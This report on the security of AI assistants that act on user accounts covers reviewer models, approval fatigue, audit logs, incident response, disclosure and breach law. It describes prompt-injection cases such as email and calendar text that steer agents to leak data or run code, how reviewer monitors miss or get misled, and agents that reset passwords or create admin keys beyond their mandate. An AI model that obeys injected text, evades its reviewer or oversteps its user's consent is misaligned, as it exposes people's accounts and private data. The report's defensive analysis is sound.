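OpenAI designed its Atlas browser to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, and in October OpenAI brought many of its functions to ChatGPT's Chrome extension, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The extension can send messages and fill in forms on sites where the user is signed in. OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026) reports that ChatGPT asks before using each new site, and the user can allow it once, always allow it on that site, or allow it on every site. Someone who allows every site while shopping may not consider that this includes their email.

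Neither Parker nor Anthropic's guide mentions recovery addresses or two-factor authentication by name. Whether these assistants stop before changing those settings depends on how the software interprets broader categories, such as "consequential actions". Outsiders could more easily test a short, explicit list of account changes that an assistant should not make on its own.

### Meta's Rule of Two

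Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to decide when an agent needs supervision. It considers three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

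Meta gives the example of an email agent that reads a spam message, collects private mail and sends it to the attacker. The developer can prevent this attack by letting the agent read email only from trusted senders, by denying it access to private data, or by requiring a person to check each message to an unfamiliar recipient.

A WordPress assistant that reads visitors' comments while signed in as an administrator has all three properties. The owner could have it read the comments in a session with no tools for making changes, then make the edits in a new session. But a summary passed from the first session to the second could carry a hidden instruction. It would be safer for ordinary code to pass only page numbers and proposed titles, which the owner can check.

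Instagram's support assistant also had all three properties. Meta had published the rule about five months before it announced the assistant for every account. The rule would have allowed the assistant to work without a human reviewer if the software had reliably validated each request. The address check was supposed to do this, but it was broken.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An assistant that reads nothing hostile can satisfy the rule and still reset a password during an errand, as Hatch reportedly did. Meta also acknowledges that human approval fails when a user confirms a warning blindly.

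### A reviewer that can't read the attacker's text

In Chrome, the main model plans each step using the content of web pages. Before Chrome carries out a step, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the unfiltered page, so text hidden in the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects a step, the main model has to plan again, and after repeated failures the main model can return control to the user.

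Parker says the critic was partly inspired by the "dual-LLM pattern" and by CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind. These designs separate the two jobs more strictly. One model plans from the user's trusted request and can call functions, while another reads untrusted material but can't call any. Text in a web page can then supply a value, such as a date or price, but can't add a step to the plan.

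A value taken from untrusted text may still be false. If an assistant takes a bank account number from a forged invoice, it can follow a safe plan and still pay a thief, so the software also needs rules about which sources may supply which values. Strictly separating the plan from untrusted text also works poorly for some tasks. When a user asks an assistant to do whatever Alice's email says, the plan has to come from the untrusted email.

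Parker doesn't report how often Chrome's critic catches a bad action, but Anthropic has published results for a similar reviewer, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the exact commands that Claude proposes. Anthropic removes the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's text. It also removes Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When the company left both in, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of cases where Claude overstepped.

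The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 commands from ordinary work at Anthropic. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Keeping hostile text away from the reviewer doesn't solve this problem, because the user's own vague request causes it.

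Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the reviewer with artificial examples, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The miss rate across all the examples, including those Anthropic hadn't been able to study, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this figure applies to attacks built to find failures, not to ordinary use.

### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to an earlier Anthropic article, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

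Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen, so developers with something to lose might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and most approved the command.

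Showing fewer prompts should help somewhat. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even early on, they missed about five out of six, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Many people may have trouble judging a line of code. A plain question such as "Make mallory@example.com an administrator of this site?" is easier to understand, although this experiment doesn't show how many people would refuse it.

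An assistant can also focus its requests for approval on decisions that matter more. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay attention when they have a real choice, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking its approach.

Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. OpenAI noticed a similar problem with its programming assistant, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the company's internal users had approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything.

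OpenAI used a second model to review Codex actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The second model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and asked the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times, compared with 720 under manual approval.

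The second model caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

On this evidence, a second model is a better reviewer of routine commands than a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer missed, so asking them as well would have added little. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

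Changes to account access are different because the owner can lose the account if the second model misses a single harmful change. A model that misses one in ten is a useful filter but shouldn't have the final say. It should be able to refuse these changes but not approve them in the owner's place. OpenAI similarly says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

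Step-up authentication can't guarantee that owners read the screen either, because they can touch a fingerprint reader without thinking. A notice sent to a verified channel gives them a second chance to check the change when they are no longer hurrying to finish the task. It might also reach a colleague who is paying more attention.

### What a log entry should contain

An owner who receives such a notice needs to find out what happened. OpenAI lists the minimum that a company should record: who started the task, which agent acted, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. For an administrator's key, an entry might look like this:

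```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-03T14:02:11Z",
  "user": "maria",
  "assistant": "Example Ltd assistant",
  "task": "connect the backup service",
  "credential_used": "token-318",
  "action": "create_application_password",
  "values": {"account": "maria", "name": "Backup service"},
  "decision": "allowed after step-up",
  "proof": "security key",
  "before": null,
  "after": {"credential": "key-7731", "rights": "administrator"},
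  "result": "created"
}
```

The log entry identifies the new key but doesn't contain the key itself, so that people who can read the log can't use it. Recording which credential the assistant used lets an investigator trace later changes back to earlier ones. If someone later uses key-7731 to add an administrator, the entry for that change will list key-7731 as the credential, and the investigator can find everything that depends on the original mistake.

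The log should also record refused actions, since five failed attempts to change a recovery address may be the first sign of an attack. But it should not include whole emails or conversations, because it would then become another collection of private data to protect.

Consumer products provide less than this. Chrome displays a work log of each step while the assistant acts, so the user can pause it or take over. OKdiario reports that OpenAI keeps no separate record of what ChatGPT's extension does, only what enters the conversation, such as page text and screenshots. A user could search that conversation, but it may not include a setting's old value or show whether the website accepted a change.

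### What an undo button can restore

The log entry has a "before" field because an undo function needs the old value. Software can use that field to restore 40 page titles at once. It should first check whether anyone has edited a title since the assistant changed it, or it could erase a colleague's correction along with the assistant's mistake.

Undo can even make an old password work again, provided the site kept its hash.

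Other effects are outside the software's control, since it can't make a recipient forget an email or a shop refund a booking. As OpenAI points out, disclosure also can't always be undone, so an assistant that reads a private file may cause permanent harm without changing anything.

Removing an unwanted administrator doesn't undo other changes made through that account, such as adding keys or plugins, so the software should use the log to list these changes and offer to reverse them. If the log is incomplete, or the intruder could have edited it, the owner has to treat the whole site as compromised.

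A change to the recovery address is especially hard to undo safely. If a thief made the change, an undo link sent to the old address lets the owner take the account back. But if the owner made it because a thief was reading the old mailbox, the same link lets the thief take the account. Clicking the link should therefore freeze further changes, and the service should restore the old address only after the person proves their identity another way, such as with a security key already registered to the account.

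## What should a vendor do first when such a failure is found?

An undo link lets one owner repair one change. A vendor whose assistant has been giving access to the wrong people may have thousands of accounts to repair, and at first it often doesn't know which ones. It should work in this order:

1. Stop the faulty feature from creating new access. Otherwise new keys will keep appearing while the vendor cancels the old ones.
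2. Save the logs and a list of existing credentials, because the later steps destroy some of this evidence.
3. Revoke the access that the feature has already created. Anyone who still has it can steal more or undo the repairs.
4. Find out what people did with that access.
5. Reverse the harmful changes, starting with any that affect who can get in.
6. Test the repaired check, and relaunch the feature only if it passes.

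The vendor must first disable the function itself. Removing a button isn't enough if outsiders can still call the function behind it, as Telegram users claimed they could after Meta's repair. A plugin vendor also has code running on its customers' sites. It can shut down its own servers within minutes, but the plugin may keep creating passwords until each site owner installs an update.

Saving evidence shouldn't delay the third step for long. If a full copy would take hours, it's better to disable credentials without deleting them. WordPress documents a short piece of code that turns off application passwords for a whole site. The passwords stop working, but their records stay in the database, including when and from where a program last used each one. The code also cuts off every other program that signs in this way, so it is only a temporary measure.

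The fourth step often requires the vendor to repeat the third. If investigators find that someone used a stolen key to add an administrator, the vendor has another account to disable.

Before a relaunch, testers should repeat the original attack and then vary it. For Instagram's assistant, they would ask it to send a reset link to an unknown address, try linking that address to the account first, and send the same requests outside the chat. People who didn't write the fix should do some of this testing, since Brave, not Perplexity, discovered that Perplexity's first fix for Comet was incomplete.

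### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, makes Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025, an intruder used tokens stolen from Salesloft's own systems to copy the records. None of the reports suggests that anyone tricked the chat agent.

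Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, traces the intrusion back to March. By June, the intruder had entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so the security of its cloud depended on the security of its GitHub account. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into GitHub or why it stored the tokens in that cloud environment.

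*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the thefts, which lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Some of the data came from support cases, where customers sometimes paste such secrets.

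Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The first figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing, and the second leaves out any victims that had not confirmed it, so the actual number of victims probably lies between the two.

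Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. In its first notice, Salesloft said the problem didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

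The first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have given Drift new tokens before anyone had established how the intruder got the old ones. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated for Salesloft, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. That was 16 days after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens. No source reports that the intruder stole any of the new tokens. But Salesloft later replaced the keys that identify Drift to other services, and said this invalidated all the affected tokens and kept the intruder from using them to get back in.

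Salesloft should have taken Drift offline on 20 August, even though the shutdown would have interrupted every customer's chat and the company may have known of only one affected connection then. Someone had obtained tokens belonging to many customers, which suggested a leak where they were all stored.

Larsen and colleagues report that the intruder deleted the query jobs used in the theft, but that this didn't affect the logs. Salesloft could therefore give customers a simple test, which was to look for successful connections that used a Drift token but came from a network address that wasn't on Drift's own list.

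Drift came back online on 16 September, with some of its connections to other services still switched off. Mandiant finished its investigation and repair work on 30 September. The relaunch wasn't necessarily premature, because by 6 September Mandiant had supported Salesloft's finding that the incident was contained. However, Salesloft's notices don't describe a test that Drift had to pass before the relaunch.

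### What to assume about a stored credential

Once an intruder has reached one stored credential, the vendor should assume that they have copied every other credential the same system could read, and warn customers accordingly. It can narrow the warning later. Salesloft started with a narrow warning, which for about a week left customers who had connected Drift to other services wrongly told that they were safe. It eventually told customers to treat all Drift integrations and related data as potentially compromised.

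To act on this assumption, the vendor needs a list of the credentials it stores. For each one, the list should give the customer, the service that issued it, what it permits and how to cancel it. The list shouldn't contain the credentials themselves, because that would make it another target for attackers.

A vendor also holds credentials it never asked for, because customers type passwords into support chats. An assistant's saved conversations may contain thousands of them. Larsen and colleagues recommend searching Salesforce records for words such as "password" and for the letters AKIA, which begin a common type of Amazon key. A vendor can run the same search on its chat history before a breach, delete what it finds and tell the customers to replace the exposed passwords and keys.

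Stolen tokens often work from anywhere, but customers can sometimes limit them to certain networks. Clari, which now shares its security page with Salesloft, publishes its network addresses so that customers can allow access only from those addresses. With that restriction in place, a thief can't use a copied token from another network, though an intruder inside the vendor's own systems still could.

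Customers can also limit what a breach at a vendor exposes by giving the vendor less access. The security company Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce (Sophos, 2025). According to the same notice, Secureworks had shut down its Drift installation and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. Sophos still replaced every secret related to Drift and asked its other suppliers whether the breach had affected them.

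### Who can cancel what

A vendor often can't revoke a credential by itself, even if its own feature created it.

| Credential | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|
| Token the vendor issued for its own service | The vendor |
| OAuth token another service issued to the vendor | That service, the vendor, or the customer who approved the connection |
| API key a customer created at another service and gave to the vendor | The customer or the service that issued it |
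| WordPress application password | Its user, an administrator, or code running on the site |

The Drift case involved two of these. Salesloft could deal with OAuth tokens centrally, with help from Salesforce and Google. But some customers had connected Drift to other services using API keys, which are long-lasting credentials that programs use to log in. Salesloft had to ask those customers to revoke the keys at each service.

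A button that appears to revoke all access may cover only one kind of credential. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a button that administrators of Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, can use to cancel OAuth access, including connections made through MCP. The button doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions, or connections approved afterwards. An intruder with a stolen browser session might therefore be able to approve a new connection, so the administrator needs to end the sessions too.

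An update that removes a feature may leave its credentials valid, for the reason given in the last row of the table. The update replaces the plugin's files, but WordPress stores application passwords with its own user data and checks them itself, so they still work even after the plugin is removed.

After pausing an agent, as Rank Math did, a plugin vendor needs to ship an update that checks every user on the site and deletes any passwords the agent created. This update would not reach owners who had already removed the plugin.

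The code can find the right passwords by their `app_id`, a long identifier that a program can send when it asks for an application password. WordPress suggests that people could circulate a program's `app_id` after a breach so that sites can cancel every password created with it. A hosting company could then search thousands of sites for it, including those that no longer have the plugin.

This works only if the program has used the same `app_id` every time. WordPress recommends an `app_id` but doesn't require one, and a program can invent a new one for each request. The method is therefore useful after an honest vendor's mistake, but a dishonest vendor can easily avoid it.

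Names such as "WAP – Rank Math Support Agent" are even less reliable, because another program could use the same one and users can edit the name on WordPress's approval screen. WordPress also gives each password its own reference number. A plugin that saves this number when it creates a password can later delete exactly that password.

### Should a vendor revoke without asking?

If a company's assistant created a password on a customer's site without permission, running code to delete it would be another change nobody requested. That would be awkward for a company apologising for the first one.

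The main argument for revoking a leaked key before contacting its owner is speed. A thief can use a key within minutes, while an owner may not read a warning for days. Cloudflare's *비인간 ID 보호*, a post about protecting the credentials that programs use, describes how the internet services company handles its own tokens. When GitHub finds one in public code, it uses a checksum built into the token to confirm that it is genuine. Cloudflare then revokes the token automatically before emailing the owner. If the token is in a private repository, GitHub notifies the owner, who can clean it up. This distinction seems sensible because far fewer people can see a token in a private repository than in public code.

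Cutting off access can harm customers, however. Revoking a token may stop a shop's orders or a nightly backup, and the owner may not know why. During the Drift investigation, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, for at least a week. Records stopped updating between the two systems, and customers couldn't use Salesloft's sales forecasts. SecurityWeek dates the reconnection to 7 September. Mandiant found no evidence that the intruder had done more than limited reconnaissance in that product, so the disconnection probably prevented nothing. Salesforce couldn't have known this when it acted.

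Deletion code can also have bugs. If it matches passwords too loosely, it may cut off programs unrelated to the vendor. Owners who accept one silent change for their own good may also find it harder to object to the next one.

On balance, a vendor should revoke a credential without asking the site's owner if a stranger may have it or if the vendor created it without valid consent. In the second case, deleting it returns the site to the state the owner had agreed to. The vendor should delete only passwords that its feature created, record when and where each was last used, and show the owner what it did as soon as they log in. If a leak is very unlikely and the owner approved the credential for something important, the vendor can warn them first and set a short deadline.

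A vendor should be slower to reverse other changes than to cancel keys. Cancelling a key rarely destroys anything the owner can't set up again, but restoring old pages might erase work the owner did in the meantime.

### What the owner should do

Owners shouldn't rely on the vendor to find everything. They should also be careful about whose instructions they follow, because thieves can send fake security warnings. After the October attack on Rank Math PRO, the company stressed that it doesn't email login or download links and told customers to open its website directly, according to IT-Administrator.

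If malware may still be running on a site, the owner has to remove it first. Rank Math told owners without a clean backup to delete the plugin's whole folder, since deactivating it wasn't enough, then remove three database entries and block the attackers' domain. They were to look for unknown administrators and other traces only after that, because malware that was still running could have rebuilt its backdoor.

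Smart Slider's *WordPress security advisory*, written after a similar attack on another plugin, also advises owners to put the site in maintenance mode and make a full copy labelled "infected backup" before cleaning up by hand. But it has them replace the infected version of the plugin first, so the copy may lack some evidence. Copying the files first would be better if it takes only a few minutes.

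The owner can then go through the site or account in this order:

1. **Keys.** List every application password, API key and token, and save the list before deleting anything.
2. **Administrators.** Look for accounts nobody recognises, and for ordinary accounts that have gained more rights.
3. **Recovery addresses and phone numbers.** Someone who controls one of these may be able to reset the password again.
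4. **Connected apps.** These may keep their access after a password change.
5. **Forwarding rules.** A rule in the mailbox can send a copy of every reset link to a thief.
6. **Removal.** Remove everything unknown. If a colleague might recognise an item, disable it while you ask.
7. **Passwords.** End all sessions, then change the passwords, starting with the mailbox because it can reset the others.

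The owner should change passwords last because malware or a forwarding rule still in place could expose the new ones. ShapedPlugin's *WordPress Security Advisory* also puts passwords at the end of its checklist, along with WordPress's "salts", secret values that help protect login cookies. Changing the salts logs everyone out, including an intruder. But if a thief is using the account, the owner should change the password immediately to get them out, then change it again at the end.

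Other users' profiles need checking as well as one's own, although Waaijer's instructions, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, cover only the latter. Rank Math's plugin attached each password to the account of whoever opened the help page, and an intruder could choose an account that its owner rarely checks. Editors' accounts need checking too, since an editor can often gain an administrator's rights.

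Someone with command-line access to the server can list the passwords for every user at once:

```bash
for id in $(wp user list --field=ID); do
  echo "User $id"
  wp user application-password list "$id" \
    --fields=uuid,name,created,last_used,last_ip
done
```

The owner also has to consider credentials other than WordPress logins. Rank Math told affected customers to replace their database and hosting logins and their keys for payment and email services.

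Restoring a backup from before the attack is usually the cleanest repair, and Rank Math and ShapedPlugin both recommend it if a suitable backup exists. But the backup also restores old credentials. If it was made before the owner revoked a stolen password, that password will work again, so the owner needs to go through the list of keys again after the restore.

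## What should the vendor disclose, to whom and when?

To restore a clean backup, an owner needs to know when the intruder first got in, and often only the vendor can find that out. The vendor also depends on outside researchers, who may discover a fault before it does. They usually report faults through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and the two agree when to tell everyone else.

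### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a plugin's assistant obeys people who haven't logged in. The process usually goes like this:

1. The researcher sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the fault.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the fault and works out which versions have it.
3. The two agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything.
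4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, and arranges a CVE identifier, which is a public name for the flaw.
5. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory that tells users what was wrong and what to do. The researcher can then publish too.

Embargoes vary in length. The public record of the flaw AppOmni found in ServiceNow appeared 81 days after the report, while Brave published 26 days after reporting the Comet flaw. An embargo needs an end date that doesn't depend on the vendor, or a slow vendor could leave its users uninformed indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days.

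Private reporting makes less sense when the vendor built the behaviour on purpose. Rank Math already knew everything Waaijer could have told it about its own Support Agent, and the help page would have kept creating passwords during an embargo.

A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, such as CVE-2025-12420, lets vendors, researchers and customers confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Vendors, researchers and other organisations can become CVE Numbering Authorities, which assign identifiers and publish a record for each. The record must identify an affected product and link to a public source. Security scanners compare installed software with these records, so a record can alert an owner who doesn't read the vendor's blog.

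The identifier doesn't show how urgent a flaw is. Customers also need to know whether anyone is exploiting it and whether an attacker could reach it on their systems, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable explains in notes from a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026).

### Is it a vulnerability if the developers meant it?

The Rank Math release that introduced the Support Agent also fixed the flaw that let editors change settings reserved for administrators. That flaw has an identifier and a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-77786* (2026). Search Engine Journal mentions no identifier for the Support Agent, although an administrator's application password gives far more power than the flaw gave editors.

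One argument for treating the two differently is that only the first was a mistake. The Support Agent's code worked as its developers intended, and no attacker was involved. If every unwelcome feature could have a CVE record, the catalogue might fill up with complaints about product decisions. Calling such a feature a "vulnerability" could also make the vendor look better by making a deliberate decision sound like an accident.

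The owner's site is equally exposed whether or not anyone intended the exposure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and the definition doesn't mention intent. WordPress's approval screen arguably expresses such a policy, since the user must agree before a program receives a password.

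The current version of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026, one day before Rank Math released the Support Agent. Under its new guidance on insecure defaults, numbering authorities should treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they introduce "un- or under-documented, surprising, or unexpected security behavior". Administrators have good reason to be surprised that opening a help page gives a company a key to the site.

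The rule should cover the Support Agent even though Waaijer found no way to turn it off. Rank Math could object that this made it a feature and not a setting, but then a vendor could escape the rule by removing the off switch.

Two other rules also support assigning an identifier. Authorities should publish a vulnerability when people other than the vendor need to act, and Rank Math's users had to find and delete the passwords themselves. If an authority still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier. On balance, the Support Agent should have one. The record could describe what the plugin did and which versions did it, without calling it a backdoor or judging anyone's motives.

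The rules cover malicious code separately, and an authority may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to be malicious. That description fits the infected copies of Rank Math PRO much better than it fits the Support Agent.

A vendor can't block a vulnerability identifier by denying that there is a problem. The authority with the best claim to a product, often the vendor itself, gets the first chance to assign one. Rank Math sends people who find security bugs to the company Patchstack, which helps to verify the bugs and get identifiers for them, according to *Rank Math SEO*. If a flaw is already public and the first authority refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides it is, another authority must assign an identifier within a further 72 hours.

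### Flaws that no customer can patch

Instagram's users couldn't install a fix for the faulty address check, because that code runs on Meta's servers. The CVE Program forbids the authorities that assign CVE identifiers to refuse one solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, although vendors have sometimes argued that identifiers are pointless for flaws that users can't patch. A CVE record that covers only hosted services must be tagged as such. ServiceNow's flaw wouldn't qualify for the tag, because some of the company's partners run the software on their own servers.

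In 2025 the security company Aim found a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot: a single email could make the assistant send private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published it under the identifier CVE-2025-32711, although customers had nothing to install. Companies that used Copilot at the time can still use the record to look up what an attacker could have read and decide whether to investigate.

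### What companies will pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, and its terms show which failures the company accepts responsibility for. In October 2025, Google started a programme for AI products that covers what it calls rogue actions. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives an example in which injected instructions make Google Home unlock a door. Another qualifying attack makes the assistant summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

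A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also distinguishes security vulnerabilities from "abuse risks", its category for features that people can misuse. A vulnerability requires a fix, but an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature that Google wants to keep, so the company adds protections around it. The distinction makes sense for a feature such as mass email. However, a vendor could also use it to excuse an assistant that reads password-reset links, by arguing that reading mail is the product's purpose.

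OpenAI's safety bounty, opened in March 2026, covered third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something else harmful, provided the attack worked at least half the time. Such a threshold saves the company from investigating flukes, but it excludes many attacks that would be dangerous if sent to thousands of people.

Anthropic rejected a report about Claude's desktop extensions, which connect the assistant to other programs on a user's computer. LayerX, a browser security company, announced in February 2026 that instructions in a calendar entry could lead Claude to download and run code. The user only had to ask Claude to check the calendar and take care of what was there. Anthropic considered this outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against, because users choose which extensions to install and what to permit.

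Anthropic was right that no single extension was broken. The user had allowed one to read the calendar and another to run commands, but that didn't mean the user had agreed to let anyone who can send a calendar invitation run commands. LayerX's report, like Aim's report about Copilot, describes a confused deputy, and Microsoft responded better than Anthropic did.

Bounties are poorly suited to cases where an assistant oversteps without an attacker. Google's two examples and OpenAI's category all involve someone who plants instructions. A person whose assistant resets a password during an ordinary task has no exploit to demonstrate and may be unable to reproduce the reset.

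### What the law requires

Vendors can choose their bounty terms, but they have legal duties once certain kinds of harm occur.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that controls personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It needn't report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company can file an incomplete report first and provide the rest in stages.

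Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It does not have to do so if, for example, it has already taken steps that make that risk unlikely to materialise.

A vendor often handles data on behalf of its customers, for example when a support assistant reads a shop's orders. If that data is breached, the vendor must tell the shop without undue delay, and the shop decides whether to notify the authority and its own customers. If the vendor waits a week, the shops cannot warn anyone during that week.

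In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours to report and requiring a report only when the risk is high. Unless legislators adopt that change, companies must report within 72 hours.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send these reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users.

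These duties apply to plugins supplied as part of a business, probably including a free plugin that promotes a paid version. A volunteer who shares a plugin without trying to make money from it is generally exempt. A vendor's servers count as part of the product if the product would lose a function without them and the vendor designed, or is responsible for, the software they run. An AI support agent that runs on the vendor's own servers would normally meet this test.

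A hosted service that isn't part of any product falls outside the Act, though larger providers may have similar deadlines under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security. Instagram is harder to classify because its phone app is a product that depends on Meta's servers.

Even if the Act's reporting duties had applied in August, Rank Math probably wouldn't have had to report the Support Agent, because there is no evidence that a malicious actor exploited it. A vendor can therefore take access without consent and owe no report under the Act, which is another reason to give such behaviour a CVE identifier. The malware that appeared in Rank Math PRO five weeks after the duties began looks much more like a reportable incident.

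Every US state has its own breach law, which generally applies when someone obtains particular kinds of data, such as a name with a Social Security number. California's also covers a username or email address with a password that would open an online account. An application password and its username fit that description quite well, but it is less clear whether a bare token does.

Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, with exceptions for police investigations and for the time needed to establish the breach's scope and restore the system. Maine also allows 30 days, but the count starts once the company knows about the breach and has identified its scope. The Maine Attorney General lists 19 June as the date Meta told users. This was 19 days after Meta discovered the problem, so it met that deadline.

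### A vendor learns on Monday at 09:00

Suppose Example Ltd sells its plugin in the EU and California. At 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, it learns that an intruder is using its support assistant's keys to enter customers' sites and read personal data. It releases a fix on Wednesday.

| Deadline | Recipient | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|
| Without undue delay | Site owners for whom it processes data | Notice of the breach, under the GDPR |
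| Without undue delay | People at high risk whose data Example Ltd itself controls | A plain explanation, under the GDPR |
| Tuesday 3 November, 09:00 | National response team and ENISA | Early warning, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday 5 November, 09:00 | National response team and ENISA | Fuller notification |
| Thursday 5 November, 09:00 | Data protection authority | Report on data that Example Ltd itself controls |
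| Wednesday 18 November | National response team and ENISA | Final report if the intruder exploited a flaw in the product, due 14 days after the fix |
| Wednesday 2 December | Affected California residents | Notice under state law |
| Saturday 5 December | National response team and ENISA | Final report on a severe incident, due a month after Thursday's notification |
| 15 days after telling residents | California's attorney general, if more than 500 residents are affected | A copy of the notice |

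Example Ltd may not know on Monday which of these duties apply. For example, if the intruder stole the keys from its servers without exploiting the plugin, the deadline of 18 November may not apply. Example Ltd should send the early warning anyway, because it can correct the details later but can't undo a missed deadline.

The legal deadlines come far too late for site owners, so Example Ltd should warn them on Monday, as soon as it has disabled the keys or found that it can't. It should also tell any company that issued the stolen tokens. If a researcher reported the problem, the vendor should tell them what it has found and when it plans to publish.

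### What a good notice contains

Owners need to know what access existed, who could use it and between which times. They also need to know what the logs can and can't show, what the vendor has revoked, what they must do themselves and what is still unknown. Example Ltd could write:

> **An intruder had administrator access to your site.** On 2 November we learned that someone had copied keys from our servers, including one our support assistant used to sign in to your site. The intruder could have added users or changed anything else on your site from 14:10 on 28 October until we disabled the key at 09:40 on 2 November (UTC). We've changed nothing else on your site. Our logs show two sign-ins with your key from an address we don't recognise, but not what happened after that. Your hosting company's logs may, so we recommend asking it to save them today. We also recommend checking for administrators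 and application passwords that you don't recognise. The full instructions are on our website, which you should open yourself and not through a link in an email. We don't know yet how the intruder got in, or whether they also copied saved chats. We'll publish an update by 18:00 UTC on 4 November, even if we've learned nothing new.

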